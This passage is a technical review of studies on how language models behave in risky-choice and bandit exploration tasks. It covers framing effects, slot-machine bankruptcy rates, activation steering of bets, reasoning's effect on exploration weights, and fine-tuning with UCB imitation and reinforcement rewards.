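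### Wording, scoring or type of model?

Framing shifted seven models' choices in the opposite direction from people's and six models' choices in the same direction. Whether a model reasons before answering cannot explain this conflict. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly, but the models without a reasoning phase in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* also showed the reversal. Those models included a Qwen3 model tuned to follow instructions, whereas Qwen3 235B had a 69-point gap in the human direction in Chandramouli and Gernand's study.

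Scoring is a more plausible cause. When a study counts safe choices, it is fairly clear which direction is human-like. When it measures a shift on a rating scale, the direction depends on the sign assigned to each scenario, and in some scenarios the scale runs backwards in one version. The original benchmark study reported biases in the human direction for 20 models, whereas the later study, which used a sample of the same scenarios, found a reversal in every model. The later study attributes this to newer training pushing models past neutrality, but quirks of the five scenarios or the orientation of the scale would also produce a reversal in every model.

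The no-card gap also depends on wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their original scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across versions, depending on the model. An average over five scenarios could easily differ widely from an average over four others.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) covers far more models, 82 from 11 families, but uses a different task. Everybody votes for A or B, and B voters die if they are in the minority. One prompt tells the model that it will survive if it chooses A and may die if it chooses B. The other emphasises that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% to the second. The shift was smallest in DeepSeek models, from 25% to 35%, while Mistral models went from 0% to 100%.

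Both prompts have the same rules except in an exact tie, so this is strong evidence that wording can decide a choice. It isn't evidence about gains and losses. Under either prompt, voting for A guarantees the voter's survival, and the only reason to vote for B is to protect others who vote for B. The second prompt draws attention to that reason. No people took part, so nobody knows whether they would have shifted as much.

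The conflict probably comes more from differences in tasks and scoring than from differences between types of model. Giving the four disaster scenarios to the seven models that showed the reversal would test this directly and fill a gap in the evidence on reasoning models. Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them insensitive to framing, but that finding came from real losses, not from changes in wording.

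All these tests end after one answer, before the agent sees the outcome of its choice. The closest sequential test is the experiment by Austin and colleagues, in which subtracting 100 from every reward made agents explore much more, even though the differences between the arms stayed the same. A loss can therefore change what an agent tries next, which matters more over a long run than a single cautious or risky choice.

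### A slot machine that returns 90 cents on the dollar

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tested six models on a slot machine where a bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times its amount, so each dollar bet loses 10 cents on average. Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its bet. The prompts used different combinations of five optional parts, including a request to set a target balance, an instruction to maximise the reward, the odds, and the payout.

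In a second task, the model chose each round between leaving with its money and taking one of three gambles. All three gambles lose money on average, but they differ in how widely their results vary. Here Lee and colleagues compared prompts with and without a request to set a goal. The table shows the share of games that ended in bankruptcy.

| Model | Slot machine, fixed bet | Slot machine, own bet | Investment task, no goal | Investment task, own goal |
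|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bet size. Some of this increase follows from the bet sizes alone, because a player with $100 and a fixed bet of $10 cannot go bankrupt in fewer than ten rounds, and GPT-4o-mini stopped after two on average. A player who bets everything in the first round goes bankrupt immediately 70% of the time.

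Lee and colleagues dealt with this by giving both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every round, and the other could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the group that could choose still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini did so even though its bets averaged only $15 to $20 under a $70 limit. It went bankrupt through many moderate bets, so the freedom to choose mattered mainly because it kept the model playing.

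Setting a goal roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate in the investment task, from about 19% to 36% across all six models. Nearly all of the increase came from the four commercial models. The increase was under 4 percentage points for Llama and indistinguishable from zero for Gemma. Telling the models to maximise the reward had no such effect. The goals also failed as stopping rules, because the models raised their target during play in nearly half of the games with a goal prompt. With a goal, the models chose the most variable gamble 38% to 42% of the time, up from 26% to 32%, although it loses no more on average than the least variable one.

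Some of the betting was rational. The basic slot-machine prompt gives neither the odds nor the payout, and only a quarter of the prompt combinations give both. Without them, a few small bets are a reasonable way to find out whether the machine pays, as in a bandit task. The failure is continuing to bet after losses mount. Once a model plays, its betting pattern cannot improve the average return. In games where they could choose their bets, five of the six models lost 9% to 11% of the total they staked, close to the 10% that the odds imply.

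### Choosing again after a loss

A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B loosened the betting rules one step at a time. When the program set a bet of $70 every round, 2% of games ended in bankruptcy. When the model picked its bet once and had to keep it, the share was 5%. When it could pick again every round, still with a $70 limit, the share was 85%. When the limit was raised to the whole balance, the share was 80%.

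With a fixed bet the model usually stopped at its first loss, whereas with a revisable one it played about 16 rounds. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to loss chasing, the attempt to win back lost money with further and larger bets. After a loss, the share of the balance that models bet rose by 58% on average when they chose their bets, compared with 10% under fixed betting. But that share rises even if the bet stays the same, because the balance has shrunk. If a player bets a fraction $r$ of the balance, loses, and bets the same amount again, the share rises by

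$$\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

A player who loses 37% of the balance on one bet and then stakes the same amount again would show the full 58%. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so bets that vary at random appear to rise. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and describe the figure as exposure to risk after a loss. The jump from 5% to 85% is firmer evidence that the freedom to revise is dangerous, but simple persistence would explain it as well as chasing losses would.

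The word "addiction" in the title describes only this behaviour. Lee and colleagues based their measures of play on signs that clinicians look for in gamblers, such as losing control of bet sizes, chasing losses and moving one's own targets. They explicitly make no claim about craving, withdrawal or experience. Unlike in a person, nothing builds up over time, because the model's weights stay the same and every game begins with an empty history. No people played these games, so the study cannot show whether the models gamble more recklessly than people would.

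It does offer some evidence on whether the models copy gamblers in text. The models often wrote about recovering losses, as the inheritance view predicts. But adding a worked example of a player who raised his bets increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. Direct imitation of the prompt therefore explains little here, unlike in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments. An instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and free betting in every model that received one.

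### Moving the bet from inside the network

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, at the moment of each choice. A simple statistical model based on this activity only weakly predicted how boldly the language model was about to bet on the slot machine. It explained 17% of the variation for Gemma and 11% for Llama, after adjusting for the remaining balance and the number of rounds played.

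They then tried to change the bets by altering the network's activity. They subtracted the average activity in the most cautious quarter of rounds from the average in the boldest quarter, and added the difference to the activity during new choices. Both models bet a larger share of their balance, and the share rose with the amount added. Removing the same component lowered the share by about 4 percentage points in Gemma and 5 in Llama. Random changes of equal size had less effect.

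The pattern that best predicted bold bets did not change the bets when Lee and colleagues added it. A developer could therefore use that pattern to detect risky betting, but suppressing it would not reduce the risk-taking. Another component did change the bets, but in Gemma only seven of ten tests across different games came out as predicted, one short of the pass mark set in advance. Lee and colleagues also chose the layers where the effect was largest, which may exaggerate its size. They measured the next bet, not whether the model eventually stopped, so it is still unknown whether the intervention would prevent a bankruptcy.

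### Balloons and card decks

An older sequential test of risk is the balloon task, in which each pump adds to the winnings and may burst the balloon, destroying them. The player can cash out at any time. Psychologists use it because people's behaviour in it correlates with the risks they report taking in real life. Suppose each pump adds one point and bursts the balloon with probability $p$. With $k$ points in hand, another pump pays on average if

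$$(1-p)(k+1) > k, \qquad \text{that is, when } k < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If each pump has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon, the player should cash out at nine points, which earns an average of about 3.5 points per balloon.

The 2023 models in *CogBench* either took no risks at all or risked everything, and none matched people's scores. Llama 2 70B and its chat version earned the same score with opposite behaviour, which makes sense if never pumping and never cashing out both earn nothing. The temperature of 0 may partly explain these extremes, because at that setting a model with a slight preference for pumping will pump every time. Across 35 models, proprietary ones took more risks than open ones of comparable size and training, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

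In the four-deck card game that Li and colleagues gave to five newer models, a version of the Iowa gambling task, every model scored better than people. This is compatible with the slot-machine bankruptcies because the two tasks require different skills. In the card game some decks make money, so a player who compares average results and keeps drawing from a good deck does well. At the slot machine every bet loses on average, so the best choice is to stop. An agent can be good at finding the best arm and still fail to notice that none of the arms is worth pulling. Ordinary bandit tasks don't test for this because they give the agent no option to leave.

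## Does reasoning before each choice improve exploration or only make it more human?

An agent that writes out its reasoning before it chooses could notice that it has neglected an arm, or that no arm is worth pulling. In the 2024 tests with five buttons, chain-of-thought reasoning led GPT-4 to explore adequately only when combined with a hint and a summarised history. Newer models often reason at length by default, so they are a better test of how reasoning affects exploration.

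### GPT-3 earned more than people and explored less

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the largest version of GPT-3 the Horizon Task, which consists of short and long games on two slot machines. GPT-3 answered without writing out any reasoning. Its average regret was 2.72 points per choice, compared with 3.24 for people. In the long games GPT-3 started better than people, but people improved more and had caught up by the last choice.

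GPT-3 did not explore strategically. Unlike people, it did not pick the lesser-known machine more often in long games than in short ones (estimated effect -0.15, standard error 0.27), and its choices did not become noisier either. After seeing one machine three times and the other once, it strongly preferred the one it had seen more, even without a reason to. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to training on text, where a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

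They also credit GPT-3 with a rudimentary form of random exploration. But they ran it at temperature 0, so any apparent noise must come from how the model handles the numbers in its prompt.

GPT-3's results show that high reward, similarity to people and good exploration do not always go together. Reasoning before each choice might therefore improve an agent's accuracy, so that it reads the record better or earns more, without making it more like people or better at exploring. It might also make the agent more human-like, or help it collect information that improves its later choices, without the other two changes.

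### Separating curiosity, noise and habit

A single press of a neglected button could reflect curiosity or noise, and a press of a familiar one could be just habit. A fitted choice model estimates how much each of these matters from many choices. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used such models to compare people with language models. For two slot machines, the probability of choosing machine 1 is

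$$P(1) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\,\frac{V}{TU}\right),$$

with

$$V = Q_1 - Q_2,\qquad RU = \sigma_1 - \sigma_2,\qquad TU = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}.$$

Here $Q$ is a machine's estimated average reward and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. A program calculates both from the rewards so far. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

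A positive $w_2$ means the agent favours the machine it knows less about, which is directed exploration. The $w_3$ term captures random exploration that depends on uncertainty. When the total uncertainty $TU$ is large, the value difference counts for less and the choice gets closer to 50/50. Thompson sampling behaves exactly like this if its beliefs match the program's. The difference between its two draws has mean $V$ and standard deviation $TU$, so it picks machine 1 with probability $\Phi(V/TU)$. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* reports that people use relative uncertainty for directed exploration and total uncertainty for random exploration.

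Take an invented choice, in which machine 1 has an estimate of 5 and an uncertainty of 3, and machine 2 has an estimate of 3 and an uncertainty of 4. Then $V = 2$, $RU = -1$ and $TU = 5$. Zhang et al. fitted weights of 0.025, 0.140 and 0.877 to people's choices, which gives

$$0.025 \times 2 \;-\; 0.140 \times 1 \;+\; 0.877 \times \tfrac{2}{5} \approx 0.26,$$

or a 60% chance of choosing machine 1. The weights for GPT-4o-mini without reasoning are 0.162, -0.028 and -0.181, and they give 61%. This choice alone cannot tell the two apart. But if both uncertainties double, to 6 and 8, people's probability falls to 48%, while GPT-4o-mini's rises slightly to 63%. People respond to not knowing, and GPT-4o-mini hardly does.

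This formula has no term for habit. An agent that keeps choosing the same machine also learns more about it, so habit can look like a dislike of uncertainty. A second model therefore adds a bonus for repeating the last choice:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,[\,Q_a + \varphi\,\sigma_a + \rho\cdot\mathbf{1}(a = a_{t-1})\,]\big).$$

A low $\beta$ means noisy choices. $\varphi$ is how many points one extra point of uncertainty is worth to the agent, and $\rho$ is the bonus for repetition, also in points. Including the repetition term can greatly change the estimate of $\varphi$. When people chose among four machines, their fitted $\varphi$ was 0.16 without the term and 0.88 with it.

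The weights are not a reliable guide to how an agent makes its choices. When Zhang et al. fitted the first formula to a Thompson sampling program, $w_2$ came out at -0.32 and $w_3$ at 0.18 instead of 0 and 1, probably because the program started with different beliefs about the machines. In a longer test of 300 rounds, a purely greedy program, which never seeks out uncertainty, got a $\varphi$ of 3.25. The weights are therefore better for comparing how agents behave than for proving that an agent explores on purpose.

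### Two stable machines

Zhang et al. used two standard tests of human exploration. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* lists these and the Horizon Task as the three most common. The human data come from earlier studies. In Gershman's stable task, 45 participants each played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new pair of machines in every game.

For the language models, "thinking" meant either using a prompt that allowed them to think out loud or using a model trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini. The table gives the two exploration weights and the average regret per game.

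| Agent | Directed ($w_2$) | Random ($w_3$) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.14 | 0.88 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | -0.03 | -0.18 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 0.03 | -0.17 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -0.04 | 0.05 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, chain of thought | 0.15 | 0.72 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | -0.01 | -0.71 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 0.21 | 0.64 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.66 | 1.95 | 14.0 |
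| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not thinking | -0.01 | 0.32 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.25 | 2.11 | 15.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.07 | 2.34 | 11.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.38 | 1.86 | 14.1 |

Thinking raised the weight on directed exploration in every model, although only slightly in GPT-4o-mini. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 came close to people on both weights. Zhang et al. conclude that thinking makes the models more human-like, which is a fair description of these two.

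But the same two models also earned less with a chain of thought. Their regret rose from about the same as people's to 39% and 47% higher. Thinking also raised regret in o3-mini, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly benefited.

The short games explain why more exploration need not pay. Suppose the machines' true averages vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, as the fitted model assumes, and that one pull reveals a machine's average exactly. After the first pull shows an average of $m$, nine rounds remain. Trying the other machine, with unknown average $\mu$, costs $m$ on average in that round, and any improvement lasts for eight more rounds. A trial is therefore worthwhile when

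$$8\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu - m,\,0)\big] > m,$$

which holds for $m$ below about 8.6. In roughly one game in five, the best plan is never to touch the second machine. UCB always tries both, and its regret was 14.7, well above people's. An agent with higher regret in this task might do better in a longer one.

Gemini 2.0 Flash with a chain of thought had nearly the same weights as people but did much worse, so the formula must be missing something. One likely gap is variation between individuals. People differed widely in directed exploration, with a standard deviation about as large as the average weight, while repeated runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash were nearly identical.

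With the strongest reasoning settings, models also exceeded human levels on both measures. The directed weight was about three times the human value in o3-mini at high effort and almost five times in DeepSeek-R1. Their repetition bonuses were 4.6 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.1 in people. The prompts told every model that it was "a real human agent", which may have encouraged human-like play. This instruction was the same with and without thinking, so it cannot explain the difference by itself, but a model that reasons has more opportunity to act out the role.

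### Four machines whose rewards drift

In the other task, the average rewards of four machines drift randomly over 300 rounds. Exploration should matter more here than in the short games, because a machine that gave low rewards when the agent last tried it may now be the best. The human data come from 31 men, mostly university students, who took a placebo in a drug study.

The table compares each model with less and more thinking. For o3-mini, these are the low and high effort settings.

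| Agent | Regret, less thinking | Regret, more thinking | $\varphi$, less thinking | $\varphi$, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,599 | 2,473 | -8.0 | -10.5 |
| o3-mini | 3,064 | 1,804 | -6.6 | -4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3,686 | 1,504 | -6.1 | -2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,551 | 1,551 | -4.2 | -2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | 1,678 | -4.4 | -3.5 |

Thinking cut regret in all five comparisons, by 31% to 59%. With thinking, only GPT-4o-mini still had clearly higher regret than people, given the models' standard errors of roughly 170 to 320 points. People had a regret of 1,509 and a $\varphi$ of 0.9, while DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 1,532 and a $\varphi$ of -2.5.

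Here, thinking made the models more accurate, but directed exploration stayed negative in every model. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash with a chain of thought chose as if each extra point of uncertainty made a machine almost 3 points worse, whereas people chose as if it made a machine about 1 point better. The models that matched people's rewards did so by exploiting more, picking the machine that looked best in 81% to 84% of rounds, compared with 77% for people.

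The negative values need careful interpretation because UCB also got a $\varphi$ of -10 in the same task, although its exploration is directed. Standard UCB assumes stable rewards and counts old pulls as fully as recent ones, whereas in the fitted model, knowledge fades with time. A negative $\varphi$ therefore shows that an agent rarely returns to machines it has not tried lately, not that it ignores uncertainty as it understands it.

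The prompt also said that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time" but not that their average rewards change. An agent that assumes the averages are fixed has little reason to recheck a machine that did badly 100 rounds ago. Working out that the averages drift is part of the challenge, so the models did fall short, but they may have had as much trouble recognising the drift as exploring. Telling them about the drift would help distinguish the two problems.

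### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

An agent's reward depends on both how good its information is and how well it uses that information. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), the February version of Guiomar and colleagues' biased-button study, measured the two separately. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then names the biased one.

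For a player who succeeds in a share $S$ of games, the gap to the best available play splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{best}} - S = \underbrace{(S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{ideal answer}})}_{\text{loss from gathering}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{ideal answer}} - S)}_{\text{loss from concluding}}.$$

$S_{\text{ideal answer}}$ is the success rate the player would have had if a program had named the most probable button after the same presses. $S_{\text{best}}$ is the success rate of a program that also learned which buttons to press, using reinforcement learning.

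Forty-six people played 100 games each and succeeded in about 61% of them, with individual rates from about 37% to 77%. Random guessing would succeed in 25%. The best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, did about as well as the average person, but the top quarter of people did about 7 percentage points better. Longer games helped only the models that reasoned. The other models' success rates hardly changed with the number of rounds, which suggests they could not use the extra evidence.

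Across models, success had an almost perfect negative correlation with the loss from concluding (-0.99) and a weaker negative correlation with the loss from gathering (-0.47). Extended reasoning mainly reduced the loss from concluding and had a modest effect on the loss from gathering.

The fitted choice model gives a sense of the size of these effects. A red result makes it 1.8 times as likely that the pressed button is the biased one (0.9 divided by 0.5), relative to each of the others. After two reds on button A and no other results, a player with perfect memory and no favourite letter chooses A with probability

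$$P(A) = \frac{1.8^{2\kappa}}{1.8^{2\kappa} + 3}.$$

The parameter $\kappa$ measures how strongly the evidence drives the choice. At 0 the player guesses, at 1 the player picks A with the correct probability of 52%, and at high values the player always picks A. Each player has one $\kappa$ for choosing what to press next and another for the final answer. The table applies the formula to the average $\kappa$ of the eight models for which Guiomar and colleagues give both settings. The two rows for people use fitted values from the same paper, apparently for the lower three-quarters and the top quarter of participants.

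| Player | Presses A next | Names A at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, less reasoning | 25% | 41% |
| Eight models, more reasoning | 26% | 76% |
| Lower three-quarters of people | 34% | 57% |
| Top quarter of people | 41% | 71% |
| Near-optimal program | 40% | nearly 100% |

More reasoning almost doubled the agent's chance of reaching the right conclusion, but its choice of the next press depended on the evidence only slightly more than before. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning can improve accuracy without improving exploration much.

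The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The model treats a player's $\kappa$ as constant throughout a game, and Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that this describes the strongest language models' presses less well than their final answers. Those presses may follow the evidence more closely later in the game. The language models could also choose unavailable buttons, while the graphical interface prevented human participants from doing so. Each such choice loses a chance to gather evidence, so part of the language models' shortfall may come from failing to follow the list of available buttons. Extended reasoning made these errors less common.

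### More reasoning does not remove every bias

Extended reasoning nearly eliminated two models' errors in weighting evidence. These errors were measured by a memory value, which is zero when every result counts equally, negative when early results count too much, and positive when recent ones do. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b had a value of -0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.14. With extended reasoning, which gave them room to go through the record, both were within 0.02 of zero.

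A preference for the first button, A, was more persistent. Guiomar and colleagues estimated how much weight each player gave each of the four letters regardless of the evidence, with 25% each meaning no preference. Extended reasoning made the weights for button presses more even in all eight models. GPT-5's weight on its favourite letter fell from 53% to 30%. But in the final answer, the weight on A rose in three of the eight, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 47% to 53%). With extended reasoning, all eight models favoured A both in their presses and in their final answers.

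This preference matters mainly when the evidence is close. According to GPT-5's fitted values, a single red on D outweighs its preference for A over D. Reasoning therefore seems to limit the effect of this bias by giving the evidence more weight, without removing the bias. In the managerial scenarios, where there was no record to add up, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring or framing effects.

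Whether reasoning makes a model more human also depends on the measure. Guiomar and colleagues found that reasoning models were closer to people on their task than Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The larger version of Centaur had a $\kappa$ of zero for its final answers and put 73% of its weight on A, so it largely ignored the evidence. Yet Binz, Akata and colleagues found that reasoning training made models slightly worse at predicting individual people's responses. These findings are compatible because a model can weigh evidence about as well as a typical person and still be bad at predicting when a particular person will make a mistake.

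Greater accuracy makes a model more human-like only until it reaches human accuracy. In six of the eight models, extended reasoning raised the $\kappa$ for the final answer above that of the top quarter of people. Any further gain in accuracy would make these models' conclusions less like people's, while their choices of what to press next would still lag behind people's.

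## Does fine-tuning teach exploration or better exploitation?

Unlike longer reasoning, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it might teach the model to explore rather than only help it interpret its past results. But better exploitation also lowers regret, so a drop in regret after training does not show which skill the model has learned. Distinguishing them requires other measures, such as how many arms an agent tries and how often it abandons the best one.

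### Imitating UCB

For supervised fine-tuning, a program first plays many practice bandits with UCB. It turns every round into a training example, with the history so far as the prompt and UCB's next pull as the correct answer. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives this answer a higher probability. Nie and colleagues did so by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi\big(a_t \mid \phi(H_t)\big)\right],$$

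where $\phi(H_t)$ is the history written as text, $a_t$ is UCB's choice, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that choice. A choice to which the model gives a probability of 25% adds 1.39 to the loss, and one at 90% adds only 0.11. The formula contains no reward. The model sees rewards only in the prompt, and learns what UCB did after seeing them. UCB tries neglected arms early and mostly sticks to a favourite later, so the model has to work out from the history which kind of choice is due.

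Nie and colleagues tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of 50 UCB runs, with either five arms and 300 rounds or 20 arms and 1,000 rounds. When both training and testing used raw histories, Flash's win rate on the 16 bandit tasks rose from 27.7% to 65.6%. Without tuning, the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached at most 60.0%, while UCB reached 90.6%.

Tuning on processed histories gave a win rate of 28.3%, lower than Flash's rate with such histories before tuning. (The paper's text describes these histories as plain summaries, but a table says they include UCB values.) The pattern reversed in the two film tasks, where tuning on raw histories gave 28.6% and tuning on histories with LinUCB's estimates and bonuses gave 89.3%, close to LinUCB's own 96.4%. Nie and colleagues suggest that raw histories contain finer patterns for the model to learn, but that doesn't explain why processed histories worked better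 in the film tasks.

The choice of practice bandits also mattered, with training on the hardest setting giving 65.6% and training on the easiest 54.5%. Difficulty may not explain the gap, because the hard runs were longer, supplying about 50,000 choices against 15,000, and the two sets used different history formats, according to the paper. Flash's training did transfer to larger problems. After training on easy bandits with five arms, it won 48.4% of its comparisons on hard ones with 20, up from 34.0% for the untuned model with a summary.

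These win rates are based on reward, so they don't measure how much the tuned model explored. Its fitted regret curve suggests that its average regret per round eventually falls to zero, but Pro's curve came close to suggesting the same, even though Pro chose poorly late in the runs.

### Learning from its own rewards

Reinforcement fine-tuning has no teacher to imitate. The model plays practice bandits itself, and training makes the responses that preceded high rewards more likely. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 by repeating the following steps:

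1. The model plays 16 bandits from a pool of 512, for 50 rounds each. In every round it writes up to 256 tokens, made up of its reasoning and an action.
2. A program draws the reward. If the response contains no valid action, the program plays a random one and applies a penalty of 5 points.
3. For each response, the program adds up the rewards from that round to the end of the game and subtracts a baseline, roughly what the model usually earns from that point. The difference is the advantage $A$.
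4. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage, including their reasoning, and lowers the probability of the others. The updated model then plays again.

The last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the new probability of a response divided by its old probability. The clip removes any gain from moving $\rho$ far from 1, so a single lucky game can't change the model much. The last term penalizes drift from the original model.

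A model can learn to explore in this way only if it already tries neglected arms sometimes. The benefit of trying one comes several rounds later and depends partly on luck, so training may credit the wrong response.

After 30,000 updates, the 2B and 9B models had lower regret on bandits they had not seen in training, but UCB still explored better. With ten buttons, the 2B model's coverage fell during the first 10,000 updates, then rose, and ended 12 percentage points above its starting level of about 40%. The model may have first learned to exploit, which brings immediate reward, and only later to explore.

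The gain is about one more button tried out of ten. If the agent always settled on the best button it had tried, trying five buttons instead of four would raise its average reward by about 0.13 per round. That would still be about 0.38 per round below what the best of all ten would give.

Training also weakened the habit of repeating the most common action in the history. When the artificial histories repeated an action at most ten times, the share of these repeat choices fell from 70% to 35%. Greedy choices, which pick the best-looking action, rose only from about 22% to 30% (calculated by subtraction), while choices of any other action rose from 8% to 35%. Most of the shift was therefore to other actions, which could be purposeful trials of new buttons or just noise. The habit remained strong when the history contained many repetitions.

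### Paying for new arms, and leaving room to reason

Schmied and colleagues got a larger effect by rewarding exploration directly. When they gave the 2B model an extra point during training for each untried button it pressed, its coverage reached 70%, compared with 50% after ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning, and its regret fell further.

This shows that the model can learn to try more buttons if training rewards it immediately, but not that it has learned when a trial is worthwhile, because the bonus is the same in every round, including the last.

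Reasoning was essential to learning from rewards. Without a chain of thought, the tuned 2B model barely matched the untuned one with a chain of thought. Doubling the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens raised the tuned 2B model's performance to that of the tuned 9B model, while a smaller limit made it do poorly. The extra reasoning requires a lot of computation, since one practice game of 50 rounds can then take 25,000 tokens.

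Imitation depended less on written reasoning. Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned the 2B model on 32,000 UCB runs, or 1.6 million choices, once with written calculations and once without. Both versions came close to UCB's regret. The small model could therefore represent a good exploration strategy, at least for 50 rounds, but had difficulty finding one through its own rewards. A written chain of thought may help the model learn from rewards because it varies from game to game, which produces more kinds of behaviour for training to reinforce.

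Training on rewards also worked in tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the situation the player faces next. Against an opponent that moved at random, the 2B model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from -0.95 to 0, going from losing nearly every game to drawing. The paper equates a score of 0.15 with winning 15% of games, but if a loss counts as -1, the score is the share of wins minus the share of losses. The model needed a list of legal moves in its prompt to play well. Tic-tac-toe has known rules and no hidden payoffs, so these results show better play but provide little evidence about exploration.

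### Three rewards for the same pull

Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of training on Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training bandits had five arms and lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt summarised the history. One set of agents trained on bandits with normally distributed rewards, which can be negative, and another on bandits with rewards of 1 or 0. Supervised fine-tuning used 32,768 UCB choices with the calculations written out. Reinforcement fine-tuning ran for 500 updates of 64 games each, or 1.6 million pulls.

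They tried three reward signals for reinforcement fine-tuning:

$$\text{raw: } r_t, \qquad \text{strategic: } \frac{\mu_{a_t} - \mu_{\min}}{\mu^* - \mu_{\min}}, \qquad \text{algorithmic: } \mathbf{1}\left[a_t = a_t^{\text{UCB}}\right].$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the true average of the worst arm and $a_t^{\text{UCB}}$ is the arm UCB would pull given the same history. Suppose the best arm has a true average of 1.2 and the worst -0.8, and the agent pulls an arm with a true average of 0.9 that returns -0.2. The raw reward is -0.2, which would discourage a good choice. The strategic reward is 1.7 divided by 2, or 0.85, regardless of what the arm returns. The algorithmic reward is 1 if UCB would have pulled the same arm and 0 otherwise.

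The strategic reward removes luck from the score for each pull, but a designer can compute it only in a simulation, where each arm's true average is known. It also scores each pull by the quality of the arm, not by what the agent learns, so trying a bad arm counts as a mistake in that round.

The algorithmic reward avoids delayed payoffs because it marks each pull right or wrong on its own. Its weakness is that UCB is greedy most of the time. In the bell-curve tasks, UCB (with $C = 0.5$) picked the arm with the best average in 83% of the first 50 rounds. An agent that always picked the arm with the best average would match about 83% of UCB's choices without having learned to explore.

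### Lower regret, more abandoned arms

Each agent played 64 test games of 300 rounds, six times as long as the training games. The table covers the agents trained and tested on bell-curve rewards. An agent counts as having abandoned the best arm if it never picked that arm from round 150 to the end, which is a suffix failure at the halfway point.

| Agent | 7B: reward per round | 7B: best arm picked | 7B: games with best arm abandoned | 3B: reward per round | 3B: best arm picked | 3B: games with best arm abandoned |
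|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.79 | 63% | 0 | 0.43 | 33% | 8 |
| Supervised | 1.05 | 81% | 4 | 1.04 | 81% | 6 |
| Raw reward | 1.01 | 80% | 3 | 0.69 | 49% | 5 |
| Strategic reward | 1.01 | 81% | 4 | 0.75 | 57% | 1 |
| Algorithmic reward | 1.05 | 86% | 6 | 0.95 | 71% | 11 |

On the same games, UCB earned 1.04 per round and abandoned the best arm 3 times, against 16 for greedy choice.

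The tuned 7B agents all earned about as much as UCB or slightly more, but they all abandoned the best arm in some games, which the untuned 7B model never did. Chen and colleagues conclude that training lowers regret partly by making agents greedier and more likely to fail early.

The numbers only partly support this. The clearest gap, six games against none, would arise by chance about 3% of the time if both agents were equally prone to abandoning the best arm, and the other gaps are weaker evidence. The paper also states that the tuned agents abandoned the best arm more often than UCB, but in its table the raw-reward agent did so as often as UCB at round 150 and less often at round 50. In the 3B model, the algorithmic reward increased these failures, and the other three methods reduced them.

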